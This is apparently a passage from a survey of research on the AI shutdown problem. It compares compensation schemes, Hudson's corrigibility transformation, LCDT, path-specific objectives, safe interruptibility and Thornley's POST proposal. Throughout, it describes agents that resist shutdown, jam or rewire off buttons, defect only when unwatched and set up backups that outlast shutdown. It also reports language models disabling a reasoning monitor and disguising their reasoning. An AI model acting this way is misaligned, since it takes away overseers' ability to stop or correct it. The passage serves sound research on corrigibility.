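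Another of their designs counts only the drinks served to attendees whose age a human has checked. The robot can't influence which attendees the human checks and usually can't tell which ones they are, so it behaves as if the human checked everyone.

### Faults that remain

Even with the causal repair, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers ordinary utility by 1, and machines that fail to stop lower shutdown utility by 50. The agent won't give up the 1, because the compensation formula subtracts the expected shutdown utility, which cancels the loss of 50. Removing the press by intervention changes how much the agent is compensated for the lost future, but the formula still cancels this loss.

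Carey and Everitt discuss a version that does better here, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It makes the agent prepare for either instruction by evaluating its utility as if the instruction were set from outside. Suppose the designers score an act by the average of its ordinary utility with the button held up and its shutdown utility with the button held down. Building machines that stop then raises the score by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 50 = 24.5, so the agent builds them.

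This agent still has no reason to look after anything that comes before the instruction. If the wire from the button to the agent is loose, fixing it uses resources and gains the agent nothing, because the agent is scored as if the instruction had already arrived. For the same reason, as Carey and Everitt note, causal indifference doesn't give the agent an incentive to inform the human properly. An overseer who knows nothing about a dangerous plan won't press the button, and the agent loses nothing by keeping quiet. The agent may also disable the button by accident. If switching off a router saves a tenth of a paperclip, the agent will switch it off even if that disconnects the button.

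Compensation also affects how an agent bets. Suppose someone offers the paperclip-maker a side bet that wins one paperclip if shutdown comes late and loses a hundred if it comes early. The bet doesn't affect the chance of shutdown. If the agent picks Allow, the bet loses an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1 = 89.9 paperclips. But the compensated agent counts only the outcome without early shutdown, so it values the bet at +1 and accepts. An agent that averaged the two cases equally would refuse, but it would always bet as if the chance of early shutdown were one half. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, claims more generally that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak indifference condition and a condition for sensible preferences between actions that make shutdown equally likely.

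*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an agent may do better by avoiding the button altogether if the designers base the compensation on what the agent could still expect on reaching it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent changing from one reward function to another would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. To address this, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward, which leaves the agent with a small stake in the new goal.

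Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) rewards the desired conduct directly. The agent's utility has five parts. Deferring to the human has the most weight, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Unlike compensation, this gives the agent a reason to maintain its off switch. But developers must define each part well. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalizing deception gives an agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition doesn't cover.

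### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. Hudson's method does not calculate compensation for each shutdown. A goal here is a reward function together with a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. An update is any change of goal, including shutdown. The developers designate certain channels for sending updates.

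The construction first adds to each of the agent's acts a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel. Refusing requires no sacrifice, so an agent that wants to keep its goal no longer has to give anything up to block updates. If the paperclip-maker could refuse shutdown, it would choose Allow, refuse the shutdown, and make three paperclips.

Hudson then makes the goal myopic by setting the discount factor to zero, so that the agent optimizes only the reward for its current action. That reward is the predicted total that the action would eventually earn under the original goal. The agent can therefore still choose actions for their long-term results, but it has no incentive to keep running until those results occur.

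The prediction always assumes that the agent refuses updates and keeps pursuing the original goal, even when the agent accepts them. Accepting and refusing therefore earn the same reward, and Hudson breaks the tie with a small bonus δ for accepting.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, refuse shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| Allow, accept shutdown | 1.2 | 3 + δ |
| Resist, refuse shutdown | 2 | 2 |
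| Resist, accept shutdown | 1.8 | 2 + δ |

The transformed agent picks Allow and accepts shutdown. Excluding the bonus, its scores are 3 and 2, the same as the compensated agent's. These scores also avoid the problem of managing the news, because refusing an update doesn't make a failed plan succeed. If the agent refuses updates, Rig is worth 4 and Watch is worth 5.

The agent receives its reward after choosing an act but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own goal or with the prediction would come too late to raise the reward for that choice.

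Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive designated updates never changes which acts are best. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. The theorem holds because the transformed reward depends only on the prediction under refusal and on whether the agent accepts, and the guarantee affects neither.

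The theorem also establishes that, until the first update signal arrives, the transformed agent can expect to do as well by the original goal as an agent that still has that goal. This result also requires that an act have the same effects whichever goal the agent has, except that the goal's chance of persisting may differ. The condition fails if overseers can read an agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it. Hudson expects such failures to favor the transformed agent, because people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

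Under the same condition, no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better when it is sure to survive updates. The transformed agent also has no incentive to stop its overseers from interrupting an action.

To cover new agents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible ones that is large enough to outweigh every other consideration. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, and its reward is again calculated as if it had refused. The proof assumes a known list of the acts that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves it to others to define that list fully, but suggests that in the short term it could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals.

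### Hudson's experiments

In the first experiment, an agent moves around a grid towards a target. On the way it must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering shutdown. One is a designated channel, which the agent may refuse, and the other is not. Each tile has its own button that disables it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile but accept shutdown from the designated one.

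Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each and tested them with both tiles active. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the 90% signal rate allows. Standard agents accepted in 6% and refused in 78%. Giving agents a large reward for accepting raised acceptance only to 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse took a detour to disable the designated tile in 62.5% of runs. When the designated tile was already off, the transformed agents always reached the target.

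In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of episodes and standard agents in 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit and picked fewer pieces of ripe fruit than standard agents, averaging 5.4 against 8.1. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, with 96% acceptance. When fruit was scarce, acceptance fell to 74% with the large reward but was still 95% for the transformed agents.

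Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop the code from running if it detected an exploit. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, though one model accounted for almost all of these attempts.

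The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid results. The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so the drop from 73% to 1% could show only that they followed the instruction. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting because the prompt didn't forbid it, but nobody trained the models on the transformed reward. Hudson expects training to produce more robust results and leaves this to future work.

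### Limits of the transformation

The transformation protects only designated channels. In the first grid experiment, the intended behavior included disabling the other shutdown tile, so the agent might resist an overseer who tried to shut it down by an unplanned route. Hudson also notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking them leaves it no worse off. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with a designated channel always leaves the agent worse off.

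The agent also has no reason to repair such a channel. If mending a broken button means losing a tenth of a paperclip, the value of Allow falls from 3 + δ to 2.9 + δ, and the bonus for accepting is the same whether or not an update can get through. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep humans informed and to ensure that shutdown does no harm. Even an agent that accepts every update can do serious damage before anyone sends one, or block shutdown as an unintended side effect of another action.

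In complex settings, the reward has to come from a learned prediction, usually made by another part of the agent's neural network. Training that part for accuracy could lead it to steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete so that neither gains from steering the agent this way.

Leaving the agent free to refuse correction is also risky if training fails. An agent that learned the original goal instead of the transformed one could reject correction, and the standard agents in the first grid experiment did so in most runs.

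## Removing the agent's influence from its own causal model

Compensation changes an agent's goal so that the agent loses nothing if it is shut down. Designers could instead keep the goal and delete the arrows from the agent's acts to the overseers' verdict in the causal model it uses to choose. The paperclip-maker would still want paperclips, but it would assign the same probability of early shutdown to Allow and Resist, so Allow would score one higher.

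### Lonely CDT

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a modified CDT that they call Lonely CDT, or LCDT. It needs a causal graph with labels showing which nodes are agents' decisions. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It finds every path from its present decision to another decision, including its own later ones, and cuts the last arrow on the path.
2. It fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own act. It works out how the other agent would respond to each act and averages the responses, weighted by the prior.
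3. It picks the act with the highest expected utility in the edited graph, as an ordinary causal agent would.

LCDT removes only the last arrow in the causal path from the agent's decision to the overseer's. An LCDT agent that writes to its overseer therefore still expects the message to arrive, but doesn't expect it to change what the overseer does.

Suppose Resist works by talking the humans out of pressing the button, and the paperclip-maker's prior gives each act a probability of one half. Early shutdown then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under both acts. Allow is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and Resist is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent allows shutdown. Another prior would change both values by the same amount, so Allow would still lead by 1. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it isn't clear how to compute the prior, but the prior doesn't affect the choice in their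 test problems either.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception. In one test, an agent passes through training points, where an overseer is watching, and then deployment points, where nobody is. It can't tell which kind of point it has reached. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the run. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on. With one point of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 5/8. An agent following the best policy therefore sometimes cooperates in training to reach deployment. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and always defects, so its developers catch it in training. Hubinger says in the comments on the post that the aim is an agent that misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training. LCDT is supposed to expose bad goals, which the developers then have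 to correct.

### What the cuts lose and what they miss

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because in its model the request has no effect on whether the person opens it. If its goal is a human's approval, it is indifferent between all the answers it could give. Shimi and Hubinger would therefore use LCDT agents mainly as imitators, since an agent can match what a trusted system would do without influencing anybody.

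The labels are a more serious weakness for shutdown. If Resist jams the off button instead of persuading anybody, with the same chances of early shutdown as before, the agent's influence runs from its act to the button to shutdown without passing through anybody's decision. LCDT has nothing to cut, so the values are 1.2 and 1.8 again and the agent resists. The same happens if the overseer is a monitoring program that nobody has labelled as an agent.

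A reader of the post made a similar point using an example with two buttons. An LCDT agent believes it can't change which button you press, but it may still swap the wires so that your choice has the opposite effect. Shimi replied that, because of this belief, the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring. That might help overseers who inspect the wiring in time.

LCDT also permits an agent to deceive a person if it models that person as a mass of neurons, none of which is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a possible way to assign agent labels from causal data, by checking whether a system's decision rule would change if its decisions had different effects. But a monitor that applies a fixed rule would fail this test, even though an agent might learn to manipulate its verdict.

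### Cutting at a chosen variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers choose which variable to protect. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. The agent maximizes only the effect of its act on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate variable Z. To calculate this, it replaces Z with the value Z would have had under a default act:

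score(A) = E[U | do(A), Z as it would be under the default]

If Z is the time of shutdown, removing the agent's influence on Z from its causal model addresses both jamming the shutdown button and persuading the human, because it removes every way the agent could gain from changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues call the substituted value "natural" and suggest three ways to get it. Designers can simulate what Z would do under a policy they trust, write a rule for how Z tends to change, or hold Z at its current value. The table applies these to the paperclip-maker, taking Allow as the trusted policy and an illustrative rule that early shutdown happens 30% of the time. It also adds a third act, Backup, in which the agent gives up the first paperclip to set up a simple machine that makes the second period's two paperclips whether or not the humans shut the agent down.

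| Natural value | Chance of early shutdown | Allow | Resist | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Rule | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Present state (still running) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Allow scores 1 more than Resist in every row, but the agent prefers Backup to Allow if the natural chance of early shutdown is above one half. The agent has no incentive to change when shutdown comes, but it will work around a shutdown it expects. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but here it leads the agent to choose Backup. LCDT's prior matters in the same way, because the agent gains more from the machine the more strongly it expects itself to allow shutdown.

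The method removes a motive, but the agent still responds to what has happened. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. Taking the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. But one act in ten is random, and if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. Similarly, an agent that wouldn't disable its monitor could still take advantage of a monitor it found broken.

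The method also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated recommendation systems whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. The method is safe only if acts that aren't aimed at the delicate variable seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it is hard to prove. Designers must also draw the causal graph correctly. Experiments alone aren't enough to estimate effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

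### Learning as if interruptions will stop

LCDT and path-specific objectives assume that the agent plans with an explicit causal model. Reinforcement learners often have none, but some learn in a way that ignores their overseers' interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) began this line of work with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers still want it to bring in boxes.

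The proposed remedy is to implement an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a prescribed policy, such as stopping, and its records look as if it had chosen to stop. A learner is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, its own policy tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. For the paperclip-maker, this would mean valuing Allow at 3 and Resist at 2.

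A learner that correctly accounts for interruptions may fail this standard. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that can earn 1 per step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step elsewhere. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 2 and the alternative 1.8. If an attempt to interrupt the agent takes effect at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent avoids that route and nobody ever interrupts it.

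Q-learning is safely interruptible. After an act that earns r and leads to a new situation s′, it moves its estimate of the act's value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over everything the agent could do next. If an interruption forces it to do something worse, that doesn't lower the estimate, because the formula uses the best next act and not the one the agent performed. The proof requires the agent to try every act in every situation infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press fail with some probability, which shrinks towards zero slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. This suits repeated pauses better than permanent shutdown, after which the agent learns nothing.

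They also prove that an idealized agent can be made safely interruptible. The agent learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid correction

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any rule that changes what an agent does. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines its actions. The paper's modified-action version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent actually takes action a in state s when its policy is π. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the function can represent an overseer who inspects the policy before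 letting the agent proceed.

They compare four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** ignores modifications, for the reason already given.
- **Virtual Sarsa** replaces the maximum in the formula with the value of a next act drawn from the agent's own policy. It also ignores modifications, since it never uses the act that the overseer substituted.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next act the agent really performs. It therefore learns that some situations lead to interference and avoids them, but it ignores interference with its present act.
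- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those that earn more. They respond to anything that affects total reward, including how the policy looks to an inspector.

Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and still ignores modifications. It is a counterexample to earlier researchers' suspicion that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about its own policy, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does.

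In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the simulated task honestly earns 0, and exploiting a flaw in it earns 1. In the real task, honest completion earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. They also ran two small grid worlds, one with an off switch that the agent could disable and one with a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made later moves erratic.

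| | Task chosen | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploit | exploit | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | yes | no |

Evolution strategies got the most reward by behaving well under inspection and exploiting the flaw in the reward when doing so gave a reward of 3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa walked into the supervisor every time, but Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious. As the whisky grid world shows, an algorithm that ignores an overseer's interference also ignores damage to itself, and none of the four algorithms handled both grid worlds well. Designers can sometimes fix this by treating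 drunkenness as part of the environment and human intervention as a change to the agent's actions.

These results concern small problems in which the agent can keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover. Much recent work on "interruptible" language models studies how well they handle interruptions, not whether they would learn to prevent them. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests models that face time limits or new information in the middle of their reasoning, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users add, revise or withdraw instructions partway through a task. Both find that capable models often cope badly.

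A closer descendant is *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), which trains language models with a penalty based on a counterfactual policy. The penalty is meant to help the models judge when a partner's intervention is useful, so the paper doesn't test shutdown either. For deployed agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. These mechanisms protect the shutdown button regardless of what the agent has learned about it.

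### Would the gap last?

An agent capable enough to need these safeguards could probably work out that its planning model is false, but that needn't change its behavior. A researcher who commented on the LCDT post describes such an agent as having two models, an accurate one and an edited copy that it uses for planning. New evidence improves the accurate model, and the agent cuts the same causal links each time it makes a new copy.

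Another commenter doubted that this could last, since the reasoning that lets an agent build a causal model would also let it notice a missing arrow. Hubinger replied that the agent should know the arrow exists and ignore it anyway. To show that LCDT is unstable, a critic would have to find a case in which LCDT recommends switching to another theory. Hubinger thinks there is none, because rewriting its own program would help the agent only through its later decisions, and it has cut the arrows to those. This stability depends heavily on where the arrows are cut. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant that lets influence pass through one other decision before cutting, and an agent using it modified itself in every test that allowed self-modification except the simplest.

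But an LCDT agent also has no reason to keep itself unchanged. Joe Collman objected that it might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger answered that it would do this in training too, where developers could correct it. That is less reassuring if the opportunity first arises in deployment. Suppose a software update would restore the missing arrows and also save computing power worth a hundredth of a paperclip. The LCDT agent installs the update for that small saving, and the updated agent then compares 1.2 with 1.8 and resists shutdown.

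The edited model can also give strange predictions. In another of Collman's examples, an agent considers burning a kite that somebody is flying. It expects the kite to be gone but the person to keep steering it, because in the edited model its act can't change what the person does. Hubinger was willing to accept this, since the agent keeps its accurate model and an imitator would have little use for such acts. The problem is more serious for an agent working in the world, which could do great harm to people's plans for a tiny gain that didn't depend on them.

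Q-learning's blind spot comes from its update rule, not from a false belief that experience could correct, so it remains even if the agent is caught repeatedly. The developers might remove it themselves by choosing a different algorithm. If they compared the four algorithms by reward in the supervised task, they would pick evolution strategies, which deceives the supervisor.

A change in the environment can have a similar effect. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that near-optimal agents that reliably shut down in one environment will also shut down in a sufficiently similar one, taking at most about one step longer on average. The proof assumes that the agents don't "play dead", which means entering a condition that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. Adding one such condition can be an arbitrarily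 small change to the environment, yet it can produce an agent that never shuts down.

The problem is even harder when the agent can build successors. If an LCDT agent writes a new AI system and labels it as an agent, it expects the system to behave the same way regardless of its design, so it will build whichever version takes the least effort, with or without the gap. If it doesn't apply the label, it may gain by writing a program that jams the off button. A path-specific objective removes the motive to build a successor that delays shutdown, but not the motive to build one that continues the work afterwards, such as a copy of itself. Developers who want successors to have the same gap would have to specify that separately, as Hudson does with a penalty for creating incorrigible agents.

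## Ignoring the probability of shutdown

An agent with arrows missing from its causal model plans as if it believed something false. An agent could instead have an accurate model and not care when it is shut down. It would know that Resist lowers the chance of early shutdown from 0.9 to 0.1, but wouldn't give up a paperclip for that. Thornley designed his neutral agents to work this way, after proving that agents with more ordinary preferences will often interfere with an off switch.

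### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the setting of his first theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options change the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem assumes six conditions:

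- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what would follow each act at the next step, and uses the prediction to evaluate the act.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
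- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The proof's main idea is that all three acts are gambles between the same two continuations, so an agent that prefers one will pick whichever act makes it most likely.

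The theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference between the two continuations. Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it ranks one at least as high as the other. If an agent with complete preferences doesn't prefer either of two lotteries, it considers them exactly equal. By transitivity, it will then prefer whichever lottery is improved.

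Suppose an agent shuts down either early or late, discovers between zero and five facts before then, and prefers more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is the same. The six possible short careers and six possible long ones make 36 pairs. The agent can be indifferent between each short career and at most one long career, so it is indifferent in at most six pairs. It has a preference in the other 30 or more, and each of these preferences could give it a reason to interfere with the button.

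The third theorem shows why an agent may tamper even though tampering usually uses up resources. Suppose an agent prefers achieving 4 now and 7 later to achieving 5 in each period, which takes only a little patience. Suppose it also considers 5 in each period exactly as good as achieving 5 and then shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers 4 and then 7 to 5 and then shutdown, so it would sacrifice 1 now to avoid shutting down later. Similar reasoning shows that an agent that prefers shutdown will sometimes make sacrifices to bring it about. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and developers want patient agents because patience makes them useful.

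An agent that is sure to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley considers which ones designers could give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead. Better Chances seems essential for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but "tampering" is a complicated concept, and they would struggle to confirm that the aversion was strong and general enough. Armstrong's compensating term violates Option Set Independence and has the faults already described. Thornley chooses to drop completeness instead.

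### Preferences only between careers of the same length

The resulting proposal is called POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a paperclip-making agent prefers three paperclips to two if shutdown comes late in both cases, but has no preference between one paperclip with early shutdown and a million with late shutdown.

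Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. To illustrate incomplete preferences, he describes someone who might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavors fits this pattern. A bad enough addition, such as raisins, would still make the person prefer pistachio. A POST-agent, by contrast, has no preference between careers of different lengths, however much either is improved or worsened.

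Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. It might trade a long career with three paperclips for a short career with one paperclip, since it has no preference between them, and then trade that for a long career with two. It would end up with two paperclips when it could have kept three. Thornley would prevent this by training the agent to stick to a plan, such as never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

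POST is about complete careers, but a real agent chooses between lotteries over them. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Allow and Resist are same-length because either could lead to early or late shutdown. He wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, and shows that this follows from POST and some further conditions.

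For lotteries with no lengths in common, Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers a possible result of the first to a possible result of the second. Lotteries that share only some lengths need a longer argument. He assumes that an agent with any preference between such lotteries would also have the most obvious ones, preferring an option that will probably turn out better and can't turn out worse by the agent's own preferences. He then arranges six options in a circle. Each turns out better than the next in two of three equally likely states, and leads to a career of a different length in the remaining state. The agent would therefore prefer each option to the next, all the way round. So an agent whose preferences never form a circle has no preference between lotteries that share only some lengths.

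Thornley argues that a competent POST-agent wouldn't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, even though it chooses at random between careers of different lengths. A competent agent gives at least a tiny probability to every career length whatever it does, so it always faces same-length lotteries. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability again, as long as it updated its beliefs in the standard way. It would also be willing to bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

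### From lack of preference to neutrality

The agent's choice depends on a condition that Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to decide the flavor, and you have no preference among the flavors. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavor of your choice for a dollar. You would refuse, because the dollar would only make some flavors more likely than others, and you have no preference among them. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce the same behavior in agents. If an agent picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't care which one it brings, and would object if it bribed the barista to hand over the one on the right.

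Combined with a lack of preference between different lengths, this condition implies neutrality. A neutral agent uses dominance reasoning, with the possible lengths as the states. It always chooses lottery X over a same-length lottery Y if X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one. Allow yields one more paperclip than Resist at each length, so a neutral agent chooses Allow.

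Neutrality prevents resistance only where resisting sets back the agent's goals. If resisting didn't lose the agent the first paperclip, Resist and Allow would be equally good at each length, and the agent would have no reason to prefer Allow. Thornley argues that resisting almost always uses at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goals.

He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that happens to be the best site. This agent would leave a switch elsewhere alone, so he recommends giving the agent several independent off switches.

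### Neutrality+

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. Thornley imagines an agent that earns money for its user and can choose between Exploit, which earns $1 in the first period and nothing in the second, and Invest, which earns nothing in the first period and $3 in the second. There is a 99% chance that the agent will run for both periods. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, because Exploit is better if the agent is shut down after the first period and Invest is better if it runs for both.

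Neutrality+ does. For each length l, let u_l be the agent's utility function for careers of that length, and let X_l be what lottery X offers given that the career has length l. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where each sum runs over those lengths, then the agent always chooses X over Y.

An expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the act. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, but still counts other uncertainty, because u_l(X_l) is an expected utility for careers of length l. Taking utility to be the number of paperclips made, the running example becomes:

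| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Sum under Neutrality+ | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The agent allows shutdown. Faced with Exploit and Invest, it compares 1 + 1 = 2 with 0 + 3 = 3 and invests.

Adding utilities across career lengths requires a common unit. Thornley fixes one with a method based on Ramsey's work. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of a short career with one paperclip and a long career with none, while another gives equal chances of a short career with none and a long career with one. If the agent is indifferent between the lotteries, an extra paperclip is worth the same to it at both lengths. Developers can choose the exchange rate by training the agent to be indifferent between a particular pair of lotteries.

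Thornley derives Neutrality+ from neutrality by also assuming transitivity and a condition about mixing lotteries. Suppose X has the higher sum but is worse than Y at some length. He takes a slightly worse version of X and transfers utility between lengths in small steps, each of which leaves the agent indifferent, until the lottery is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers this lottery to Y, and transitivity then implies that it prefers X to Y.

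The resulting agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown. If an extra dollar counts equally in careers of every length, the agent acts as if all lengths were equally likely. If an extra dollar in a short career counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one, it acts as if the short career were half as likely as the long one.

The exchange rate can affect what the agent does about a shutdown it won't resist. Backup, the machine that makes two paperclips whether or not the humans shut the agent down, scores 2 + 2 = 4, the same as Allow. If gains in short careers count for slightly more, the agent chooses Backup and arranges for its work to continue after shutdown.

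Thornley also wants his agents to avoid damage. A robot that was neutral about every way of ceasing to work might walk into traffic, so he suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Suppose the signal will arrive at the fifth step whatever the robot does. Crossing a busy road gives the robot an even chance of collecting four units of trash or none, while waiting lets it collect three for certain. Because the timing of shutdown is the same either way, the robot compares an expected two units with three and waits.

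### The tax-dodger

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares an agent that ignores its chance of a longer career to a tax-dodger who doesn't pay because he reasons that he will be better off keeping his money whether or not he goes to jail. This is the same mistake as in the windshield example, because paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems describe agents that people have asked to shut down.

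Thornley's reply to the windshield objection applies here too. The tax-dodger would rather pay his taxes and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, but a POST-agent has no such preference between careers of different lengths.

The mathematics supports him. With two states, the gain or loss from shifting probability between them, which dominance reasoning leaves out, is

[p_A(late) − p_B(late)] · [u(B, late) − u(B, early)]

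The difference in utility between jail and freedom is large for the tax-dodger, but the corresponding difference between a short and a long career has no meaning for Thornley's agent. The agent's preferences determine how much an extra paperclip is worth at each career length, but not how a short career compares with a long one. Adding 10 to the utility of every long career would therefore leave its preferences unchanged. The sums under Neutrality+ would rise from 4 for Allow and 2 for Resist to 14 and 12, so Allow would still lead by 2. The expected utilities that favor Resist, however, depend on the comparison the agent doesn't make. They would rise from 1.2 for Allow and 1.8 for Resist to 2.2 and 10.8, multiplying Resist's lead by more than fourteen.

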